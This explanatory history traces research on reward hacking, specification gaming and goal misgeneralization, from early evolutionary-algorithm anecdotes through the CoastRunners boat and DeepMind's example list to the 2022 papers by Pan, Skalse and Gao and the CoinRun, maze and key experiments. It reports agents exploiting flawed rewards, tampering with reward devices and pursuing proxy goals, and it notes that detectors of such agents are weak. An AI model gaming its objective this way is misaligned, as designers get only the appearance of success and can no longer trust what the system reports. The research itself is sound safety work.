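William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

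The stories are much older than the collection. The table gives further examples, with the year of the event or of its first publication.

| Year | What the researchers wanted | What scored well |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier | Forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero |
| 1997 | A program to play five-in-a-row on an endless board | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |
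| 1999 | A map of underground rock, worked out from the echoes of explosions | Chaotic piles of rock that an expert dismissed at once |
| 2005 | Video-game robots that walk around walls | A wiggle that carried the robots up the walls |
| 2008 | A system of lenses | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
| 2013 | Soft robots that move across the ground | Bodies of a few cells that vibrated along, because the simulator took coarser time steps for small bodies |
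| 2018 | A high score in the Atari game *Q\*bert* | Moves that kept the game on its first level while the score climbed to nearly a million |

Only the last of these came after alignment researchers had made reward hacking a topic in machine learning.

Two of the researchers in the table did more than fix the bug. Robert Feldt, who worked on the aircraft brakes, later proposed that engineers use evolution to find faults in software, and his papers helped start a branch of software engineering. Marc Schoenauer and three co-authors published the rock maps in 1999 under the title *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. They recognized and named a general pattern in their failure, but they saw it as a useful way to improve fitness functions and did not present it as a danger.

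The collection has closer ties to alignment theory than the events it describes. Lehman and colleagues trace the idea for it to a suggestion made at a Michigan State University laboratory over a decade earlier, and they mainly wanted to preserve the stories and persuade biologists that digital evolution is real evolution. But near the end of the paper they connect the misspecified fitness functions with reward hacking and cite Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The revised text also cites a 2019 article by Lehman on the safety of evolutionary methods. Alignment researchers later added many of the anecdotes to a public list of such failures.

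## How reward bugs became the study of specification gaming

Evolution researchers told stories about reward bugs as comic relief. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues used such stories as evidence that the bugs might have common causes. They noted that objectives had gone wrong in evolved circuits, advertising software and video games, and suggested that reward hacking might be "a deep and general problem". By 2022, researchers had a public list of examples, a formal definition, and formulas for how far a system can pursue a proxy before the results get worse.

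### From examples to causes

Much of the paper's evidence came from practitioners. Amodei and colleagues cited Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits of 1997 and the later circuit that became a radio. For feedback loops, they cited research on online advertising by Léon Bottou, who later helped develop invariant risk minimization, and an article by D. Sculley and co-authors on technical debt from machine learning. Other references came from people who reasoned about very capable agents. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that an agent could use to distort its own perceptions so that it appeared to receive a high reward.

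Amodei and colleagues sorted reward failures by cause, one of which was Goodhart's law. Another was that agents see only part of their surroundings, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Rewarding abstract achievements may require a neural network to recognise them, and that network may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs. Feedback can also distort a measure. If software shows popular advertisements in larger type, more people will click on them, and a brief burst of popularity can become permanent. Finally, some physical device has to calculate the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that device.

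From these causes, Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, because longer programs contain more bugs and complicated agents would find more ways to cheat. Fixing individual bugs could not test this prediction, because each fix concerns one agent and one reward. They also suggested remedies for researchers to try, such as combining several rewards, or planting a loophole as a trip wire and stopping any agent that used it.

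### The boat race

Six months later, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a new case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

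Clark and Amodei found this failure by accident. They had put *CoastRunners* into an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score reflected how well a player raced. But the discovery was not independent of alignment research, because Amodei was already a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, and the post refers readers to that paper. Someone who only wanted a benchmark could have dropped the game, whereas Clark and Amodei published the failure as an example of a general difficulty.

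The boat's laps resemble those of the bicycle that circled its starting point in 1998. The 1999 theorem on reward shaping explains both, because a loop that earns a net reward is worth repeating. Randløv and Alstrøm designed the bicycle's reward themselves, but OpenAI took the boat's reward from a commercial game designed for human players.

Researchers then began to produce such failures on purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents very small test environments, some of which let an agent exploit errors in its reward. Two standard algorithms learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but failed to do what the designers wanted. The designers expected this because neither algorithm had any way to handle the problem. The environments let researchers compare future agents, but they offered little information about when an ordinary engineer's reward would fail.

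### A list of loopholes

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several people's collections of examples into a public list of specification gaming. The list started with about 30 examples, and anyone could submit more through an online form. She wanted clear cases and tried to leave out behaviour that was merely surprising or poor.

Deciding what counts as specification gaming takes judgement. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. The arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open, which might be welcome behaviour in a broken robot. The sources also vary in quality. Many entries cite scientific papers, but others rely on a YouTube video, a comment on a web forum, or a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors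 at the back.

Alignment researchers assembled the list, but by this report's count, 54 of the 62 entries in the later copy come from work with no obvious connection to alignment research. The other eight are the boat race and seven cases from projects on human feedback or human oversight of agents. The count is approximate because it is based on authors and titles, not a check of every bibliography. At least one of the 54, the pinball agent described by Lapuschkin and colleagues, comes from a paper that mentions safety research. Of the 62 entries, 22 have a source dated 2013 or earlier, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

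DeepMind published an essay about the list two years later. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) says the list had around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers had rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

The essay also helps explain why practitioners had often moved on from such results. Someone developing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can find a way to earn a high reward. By that standard the upside-down block is a success, and it counts as a failure only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues placed the block on a spectrum with move 37, the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, and admitted that they had no objective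 way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

Like Amodei and colleagues, they expected the problem to grow as algorithms improved. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to what the designer wanted, while a better one finds the loophole. The list could not be used to test this prediction because it includes only agents that exploited a loophole, and leaves out those that could have but did not. It was more useful for answering people who hear about one loophole and tend to suggest closing it. Krakovna found that this response was harder to maintain after fifty examples.

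### More capable agents

In 2022, three teams with ties to alignment research studied reward hacking systematically. The first included Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, led the second, and the third included John Schulman, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*. Skalse's team believed that the first team's paper was the first peer-reviewed work devoted specifically to reward hacking. It appeared nearly forty years after Lenat's heuristic was credited with the work of other heuristics.

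In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the prediction that more capable agents would exploit a faulty reward more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents with a separate "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

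One task was to control a car joining a motorway from a side road. The true reward favoured short average journey times, and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but large networks stopped it on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

Some invented figures show how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the tenth car merges, all of them drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it waits, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds, while the tenth stands still for 300 seconds and then takes another 40 to drive its kilometre. While the nine are driving, the average speed is 22.5 metres per second instead of 20, so the proxy improves. But the average journey takes 70 seconds instead of 50.

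The table gives the results for all nine proxies. A "sudden" fall is what Pan and colleagues called a phase transition, in which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at some network size and the true reward drops sharply.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Sudden fall |
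| Traffic | Average speed used instead of journey time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic restrictions | Cost to health counted too little | No fall |
| Epidemic restrictions | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Smooth movement counted too little | No fall |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Penalty added for shooting | No fall |
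| Insulin dosing | Health risk used instead of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly. These numbers depend on what the team varied. In *Riverraid*, undercounting smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but in a separate test the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The numbers also depend on the team's choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though a doctor might well prefer the proxy.

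The traffic results don't have that weakness, since nobody wants a car to wait forever. An engineer who noticed the stationary car could have rewarded short journeys instead, which would have removed the incentive to park it. But that fix would not have revealed that the faulty reward had worked acceptably with smaller networks. Engineers often test a reward on a small model before training a large one, and in four of these cases the small model would have shown little sign of the problem.

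Two other obvious precautions also looked weak. The first is to check that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together, but in most of the environments they were positively correlated even where the agent exploited the proxy. The second is to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on five sets of agents, using a scale on which 100 per cent is perfect and guessing scores 50. Each detector scored below 60 on at least one set. The detector that did best on the epidemic task, with 88.1, scored only 57.1 on one of the traffic tasks.

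### A proxy that could never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy could be safe no matter how training went. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π can expect to collect, and J₂(π) for its expected reward under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

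Training on the proxy could then replace π′ with π, which raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Consider two policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
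| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. An engineer could fix this by adding the bedroom to the proxy, as long as the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely leaves it. The proxy then leaves out only the kitchen, and the 1 point for cleaning it can equal the loss from one missed room but not exceed it.

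The repair fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. They score 0.5 and 0 on the repaired proxy, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy again reverses their order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

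The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later occasions discounted. Small changes in behaviour therefore add up simply. In the cleaning example, suppose a policy lowers the chance of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and raises the chance of cleaning the kitchen by 0.2. The repaired proxy falls by 0.1 and the true reward rises by 0.1. Some change of this kind exists whenever the two rewards weigh behaviour differently and the policy is free to vary a little in every direction. For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

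The result changes if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, such as those that never act at random. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies do not all behave alike. But the proxy must be chosen carefully. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy fails, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

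In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell had asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues considered how a proxy ranks every pair of policies, because training often stops short of the best one. They acknowledged that this standard is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only two policies it misorders are almost equally good or would never be reached in training. It also counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a very good outcome. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might not reward solving climate change, but this does little harm because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that by accident.

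A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues noted that engineers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. But the theorem establishes something that no series of repairs could have settled. Patching a simple proxy each time it fails won't make it safe under every amount of training, because unless the patches make it rank every policy correctly, it will still rank some worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues concluded that safety has to come from limiting the policies available, controlling how hard the system optimises, or using methods that don't maximise a reward.

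### A curve for Goodhart's law

Engineers using a hackable proxy need to know how far they can optimise it before results get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Companies train these models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is tuned to get high scores from the reward model. Researchers had often seen answers get worse when this tuning went too far, but collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect was expensive.

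The team, all at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its judgements as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those judgements to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score the answers.

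They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

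With d for the square root of KL, the gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the small reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors worsen them later. The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it happens at ln d = α/β − 1.

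For an invented reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d = 2. That is a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The gold score falls to about 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to about 0.66 with 60,000. The small reward model's own score would still be highest for the answer picked from the 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Because α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, the team could estimate the best achievable score for a new one. With the formulas, engineers can estimate in advance where the decline will begin and how much a better reward model would postpone it, rather than waiting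 for bad answers and stopping training earlier next time.

The curves also helped separate explanations of Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished four versions of it in 2018. In the simplest, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so a high proxy score is partly luck. If the true value and the noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true value. Under the paper's assumptions about the noise, the proxy would overstate how good high-scoring answers are, but a higher proxy score would still always mean a better answer on average. The gold score in the experiments eventually fell, so noise of that kind could not be the whole explanation.

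Unlike in the traffic experiments, greater size did not lead to more reward hacking when Gao and colleagues tuned language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gained less from the tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, and both models started from fluent human-style answers, whereas Pan and colleagues trained their traffic agents by trial and error over a much wider range of sizes. The prediction from *Concrete Problems* therefore held in some settings but has not been proven in general.

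The gold model is also a stand-in for human judges. Its scores are always consistent, unlike theirs, and it belongs to the same family of networks as the models it evaluates. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The language models in these experiments belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and researchers have since found reward hacking in far more capable models that write software. Later work has mostly extended the theory rather than overturned it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites another formal definition of reward hacking, from 2024, and several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. It also connects the problem with economists' work, from 1991 onwards, on employers who can observe only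 part of what their workers do.

Engineers have also begun to tune language models directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this does not prevent overoptimisation, even though it leaves no separate network to exploit. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted how often another language model, GPT-4, preferred the tuned model's answers, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The researchers also tried correcting for answer length, which smaller models tended to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

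## The CoinRun experiment and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking requires a flawed reward. In 2019, alignment theorists argued that a trained system could pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was correct, and they suggested small experiments that might show this. By 2021, a team had produced the failure in CoinRun, a video game that other researchers already used to test how well agents handle new levels.

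### What the theorists expected

Hubinger and colleagues began by observing that training is a search for network parameters that score well on what they called the base objective, such as the reward. The resulting network might also search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best one. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and called the standard it uses to pick plans the mesa-objective. Engineers write only the base objective, so the mesa-objective is whatever happened to work during training.

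An engineer therefore has to solve both outer alignment, which means writing a base objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues compared a failure of inner alignment to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who may choose not to have children. They meant the analogy to be evocative and did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

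A network's behaviour may not reveal whether it searches internally. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also defined a behavioural objective, the goal a system appears to pursue, judging from its behaviour. Experimenters could look for one in any agent, whether or not it searched.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019), one of the co-authors, then distinguished failures of capability from failures of goal, three years before Ngo and colleagues did. Researchers usually measured robustness as one quantity, the drop in a system's score, but Mikulik proposed two kinds of robustness, one for capabilities and one for alignment. He suggested that some systems might be safer if new situations confused them completely than if they stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. He admitted that there was no obvious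 way yet to measure the two separately.

Hubinger also published a list of possible tests, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Paul Christiano. One was to train an agent in a setting where several simple goals explained the reward equally well, then test it where those goals led to different behaviour. He wanted to learn which proxies agents tend to adopt, and he thought a clear demonstration could help persuade people that inner alignment was "a real issue".

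Two detailed designs followed in late September 2019, three days apart. Hubinger proposed training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moving the arrow in a larger maze to see whether the agent went to the exit or the arrow. He worried that the result might look trivial, since nobody should be surprised if an agent confuses two goals the experimenter has made identical. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, where two goals would be closely linked but not identical.

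### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. An agent that sees many different levels cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. The team normally trained each agent on 100,000 levels, using an ordinary neural network and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

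In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else changes the score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random place that the agent could reach. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles as well as it had in training.

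The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. Running to the right had earned the same points in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn. In slides about the work, Langosco and colleagues compared this failure with a capability failure, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's visual input. Both changes lower the reward, but the agent keeps its skill only when the coin is moved.

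Song and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun in 2019 but reported only their reward, which could not have shown whether an agent had failed in capability or pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues counted these failures separately, treating agents that died or got stuck as capability failures and agents that missed the coin but reached the end of the level as having pursued the wrong goal.

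The standard version of CoinRun always puts the coin at the right, so the team did not need to rig the training to get this result. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the experiments, jbkjr (Koch's user name) and Langosco (2021) also examined an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ignored the moved coin too. So at least one published agent already had this fault, and finding it took only a change to the test levels.

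Jacob Hilton, who had helped create Procgen, agreed in a comment on the 2021 post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also pointed out that the published agent had been trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so its test levels were less familiar than the team may have realised. This complicates the analysis of that agent but not the results for agents trained and tested on the newer version.

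When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often, and more randomisation helped further. One reader of the 2021 post estimated from its graph that the 2 per cent change cut the failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents trained with randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often, which the post did not explain.

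Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels, or 2,000 out of 100,000, penalised the agent only slightly for ignoring it. As a rough estimate, if an agent that always runs right hits half of the moved coins by accident, it misses the coin in 1 per cent of all levels and loses an average of 0.1 points out of 10. But no training level rewarded the agent for ignoring the coin, so even this small penalty pushed it towards seeking the coin.

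Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten random seeds. Their agent also ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it in any part of the level.

The two teams' results differed on whether the agent was drawn to the coin at all. In the repeat experiment, the original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it found moved coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin as well as to the right. Differences in algorithms and networks could explain the disagreement.

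### Corners, colours and keys

The maze experiments used the same method. In the original Procgen maze, a mouse looks for cheese that has been placed at random. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then moved it. The agent ignored the cheese and navigated unfamiliar mazes to the corner.

The problem was harder to fix in this maze than in CoinRun. The team trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. The agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner will often find cheese placed nearby, so small variations probably did little to penalise the wrong rule. The amount of variety needed depends on how often the intended goal and the proxy lead to different rewards.

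In a second maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position gave no clue. It then faced a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. In the 2021 version, the agent trained with a yellow gem and then had a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it again preferred the matching colour. Geirhos and colleagues had already reported that image classifiers favour some visual features over others, sorting by texture and largely ignoring shape.

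The team also built Barnett's design. The agent picks up keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. Training used twice as many chests as keys, while the test used twice as many keys as chests.

In a training maze with four keys and eight chests, for example, the agent can open at most four chests. Every key is useful and chests are easy to find, so an agent that just hunts for keys does well. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, half the keys are worthless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in a corner of the screen to show what the player is carrying.

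This example answers Hubinger's worry about triviality better than the mazes do, because collecting keys and opening chests never earned identical rewards. Keys were just more frequent signs of progress than opened chests. But the harm was often mild. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 200 steps late was worth about 18 per cent less. The team described the behaviour as routine but did not report how often it occurred.

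### Two wrong goals in one agent

PPO trains two parts of a network together. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, and the actor chooses the moves. The actor learns from the critic's estimates but does not use them during play. Langosco and colleagues checked whether both parts of the CoinRun agent had learned the same proxy.

The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This fits either of two proxies, moving right or heading for the final wall, because both take the agent to the wall in ordinary levels.

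The team then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent reached the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. But the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither valued the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

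In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches among plans. The CoinRun result does not show that the agent does this, because a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues stated that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Hubinger had expected that the experiment might need a network with a special layer for optimization, but the team produced the failure with an ordinary network.

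### How the experiment came about

According to Langosco and colleagues' list of contributions, Langosco and Koch independently had the idea of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested Procgen and thought of moving the coin. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form teams to work on AI safety, brought the team together. The camp and Open Philanthropy funded the work, and Sharkey also had support from the German Research Foundation and a fund for the long-term future. Shah and Hubinger advised the team throughout.

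jbkjr and Langosco wrote that the problem might already seem obvious to people who worked on alignment, but they hoped to convince other machine-learning researchers. They wanted CoinRun to demonstrate inner alignment failures as the boat race had demonstrated faulty rewards. The experiment came from alignment theory by every test of independence used here.

Some of the ideas behind goal misgeneralization came from machine learning practitioners. Langosco and colleagues credited a 2010 paper by Singh and co-authors, on what motivates reinforcement-learning agents, with observing that complex environments contain many proxies for a difficult goal. Singh and co-authors had also drawn the comparison with evolution. They considered proxies useful because an agent with limited experience often earns more of the true reward when its designers train it on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues traced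 the alignment concern about proxies to informal writing by Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2016.

In the 2021 paper, the team used the term "objective robustness failures". They later adopted "goal misgeneralization", which Shah had proposed, to avoid having two terms for the same phenomenon.

### Telling an agent from a device

David Krueger, who joined after the first version of the paper, proposed a definition based on a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and co-authors. The method compares two explanations of a path τ that a system has taken. One is that the system is an agent, which acts to achieve some goal R. The other is that it is a device, which follows a fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

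p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns a low reward in the new environment while p_agent is on average greater than p_device. The system's path is then easier to explain by a goal than by a reflex, but the goal is the wrong one.

Suppose a system takes a winding ten-step route that is the only shortest path to some square on a board of 400 squares. A device that moves at random in one of four directions at each step would take this route about once in a million attempts. An agent that picked one of the 400 squares at random and took the shortest path there would take it about once in 400, so the agent is the better explanation by a factor of roughly 2,600. The real calculation is harder because it includes many rules besides moving at random and allows agents to make mistakes.

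The team tested the definition on four kinds of path in a small grid. A lower number in the middle columns means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
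| At random, until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified the wandering path as a device, with odds of about 14 to 1, and the other three paths as agents. It does not by itself distinguish the path to the wrong place from the path to the right one, so the definition also needs the low-reward condition.

The team generated these paths with hand-written rules, not a trained network, and designed one to resemble the behaviour of its maze agents. The table therefore shows that the formulas sort clear cases as intended, but it does not classify the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues admitted that the calculation quickly becomes impossible for large environments and that a sensible list of possible goals is hard to write down. They added that a system made of several agents does not fit either explanation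 well.

### Examples built and examples met

Shah and colleagues offered a looser definition of goal misgeneralization that also applies outside reinforcement learning. The system's behaviour in the new situation must fit some other goal and not the intended one, and the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They counted a system as capable of a task if, with a little tuning, it could learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch, but they called this account of capability provisional. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

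They applied it to five main examples. They designed three for the purpose and took the other two from systems built for other reasons.

| Example | Source | What the designers wanted | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and monsters | Designed | Collect shields only while there are monsters about | Went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Trees | Designed | Chop slowly enough for trees to grow back | Chopped down nearly all of them |
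| Arithmetic | Designed | Ask for unknown values, then answer | Asked a question even when nothing was unknown |
| Coloured spheres | Met in the wild | Visit the spheres in the right order | Followed a partner in the wrong order |
| InstructGPT | Met in the wild, but disputed | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Gave detailed advice on stealing |

The monster agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields protected the agent from them. In a 200-step test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this agent kept collecting shields, even though it had never been rewarded for collecting one. Agents trained for 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem. The agent's behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when they were useful.

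In the tree example, the agent learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. As it became skilled, it cut down trees faster than they could regrow, so its own success created the new situation. It eventually learned restraint. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

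In the arithmetic example, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked dialogues instead of training it for the task. Each dialogue had exactly two unknown quantities. Gopher performed well with one or three unknowns. With none, as in 6 + 2, it generated a question to the user about the value of 6 before giving the answer, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known.

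The spheres experiment is more informative because the researchers who trained that agent were studying how an agent can learn from others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In some episodes a partner visited the spheres in the correct order and might vanish partway, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It received no reward for following, though its training included a separate task of predicting where the partner was.

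At test time the agent met a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, and it followed that partner too. Its inputs included its recent reward, so it could in principle have used the mounting penalties to work out that the order was wrong. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

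This agent is evidence that goal misgeneralization can arise when nobody intends it, but only its training was "in the wild", because the test used a partner invented to always lead the agent astray. One agent is also little evidence of how common the failure is, and Shah and colleagues called for studies to estimate how often it occurs.

### Disputes about the category

The spheres example is the best reply to the objection that these are ordinary capability failures, in which the agent could not adapt to a changed environment and talk of goals adds nothing. The upside-down agent and the misled agent both faced a change they could not handle, but their results were very different. An agent that is merely stuck usually ends up with a reward of about zero, while the agent that skilfully followed a bad partner collected heavy penalties.

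The boundary between capability failures and goal failures is still unclear in many cases. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one reader's example of a pure capability failure was a classifier that mislabels a panda. Another asked why this was not a failure of the goal "classify pandas accurately". A third participant conceded there is no fully principled way to divide an imperfect agent's behaviour into abilities and preferences, but thought that people can often tell in practice, for example by giving the system a little more training.

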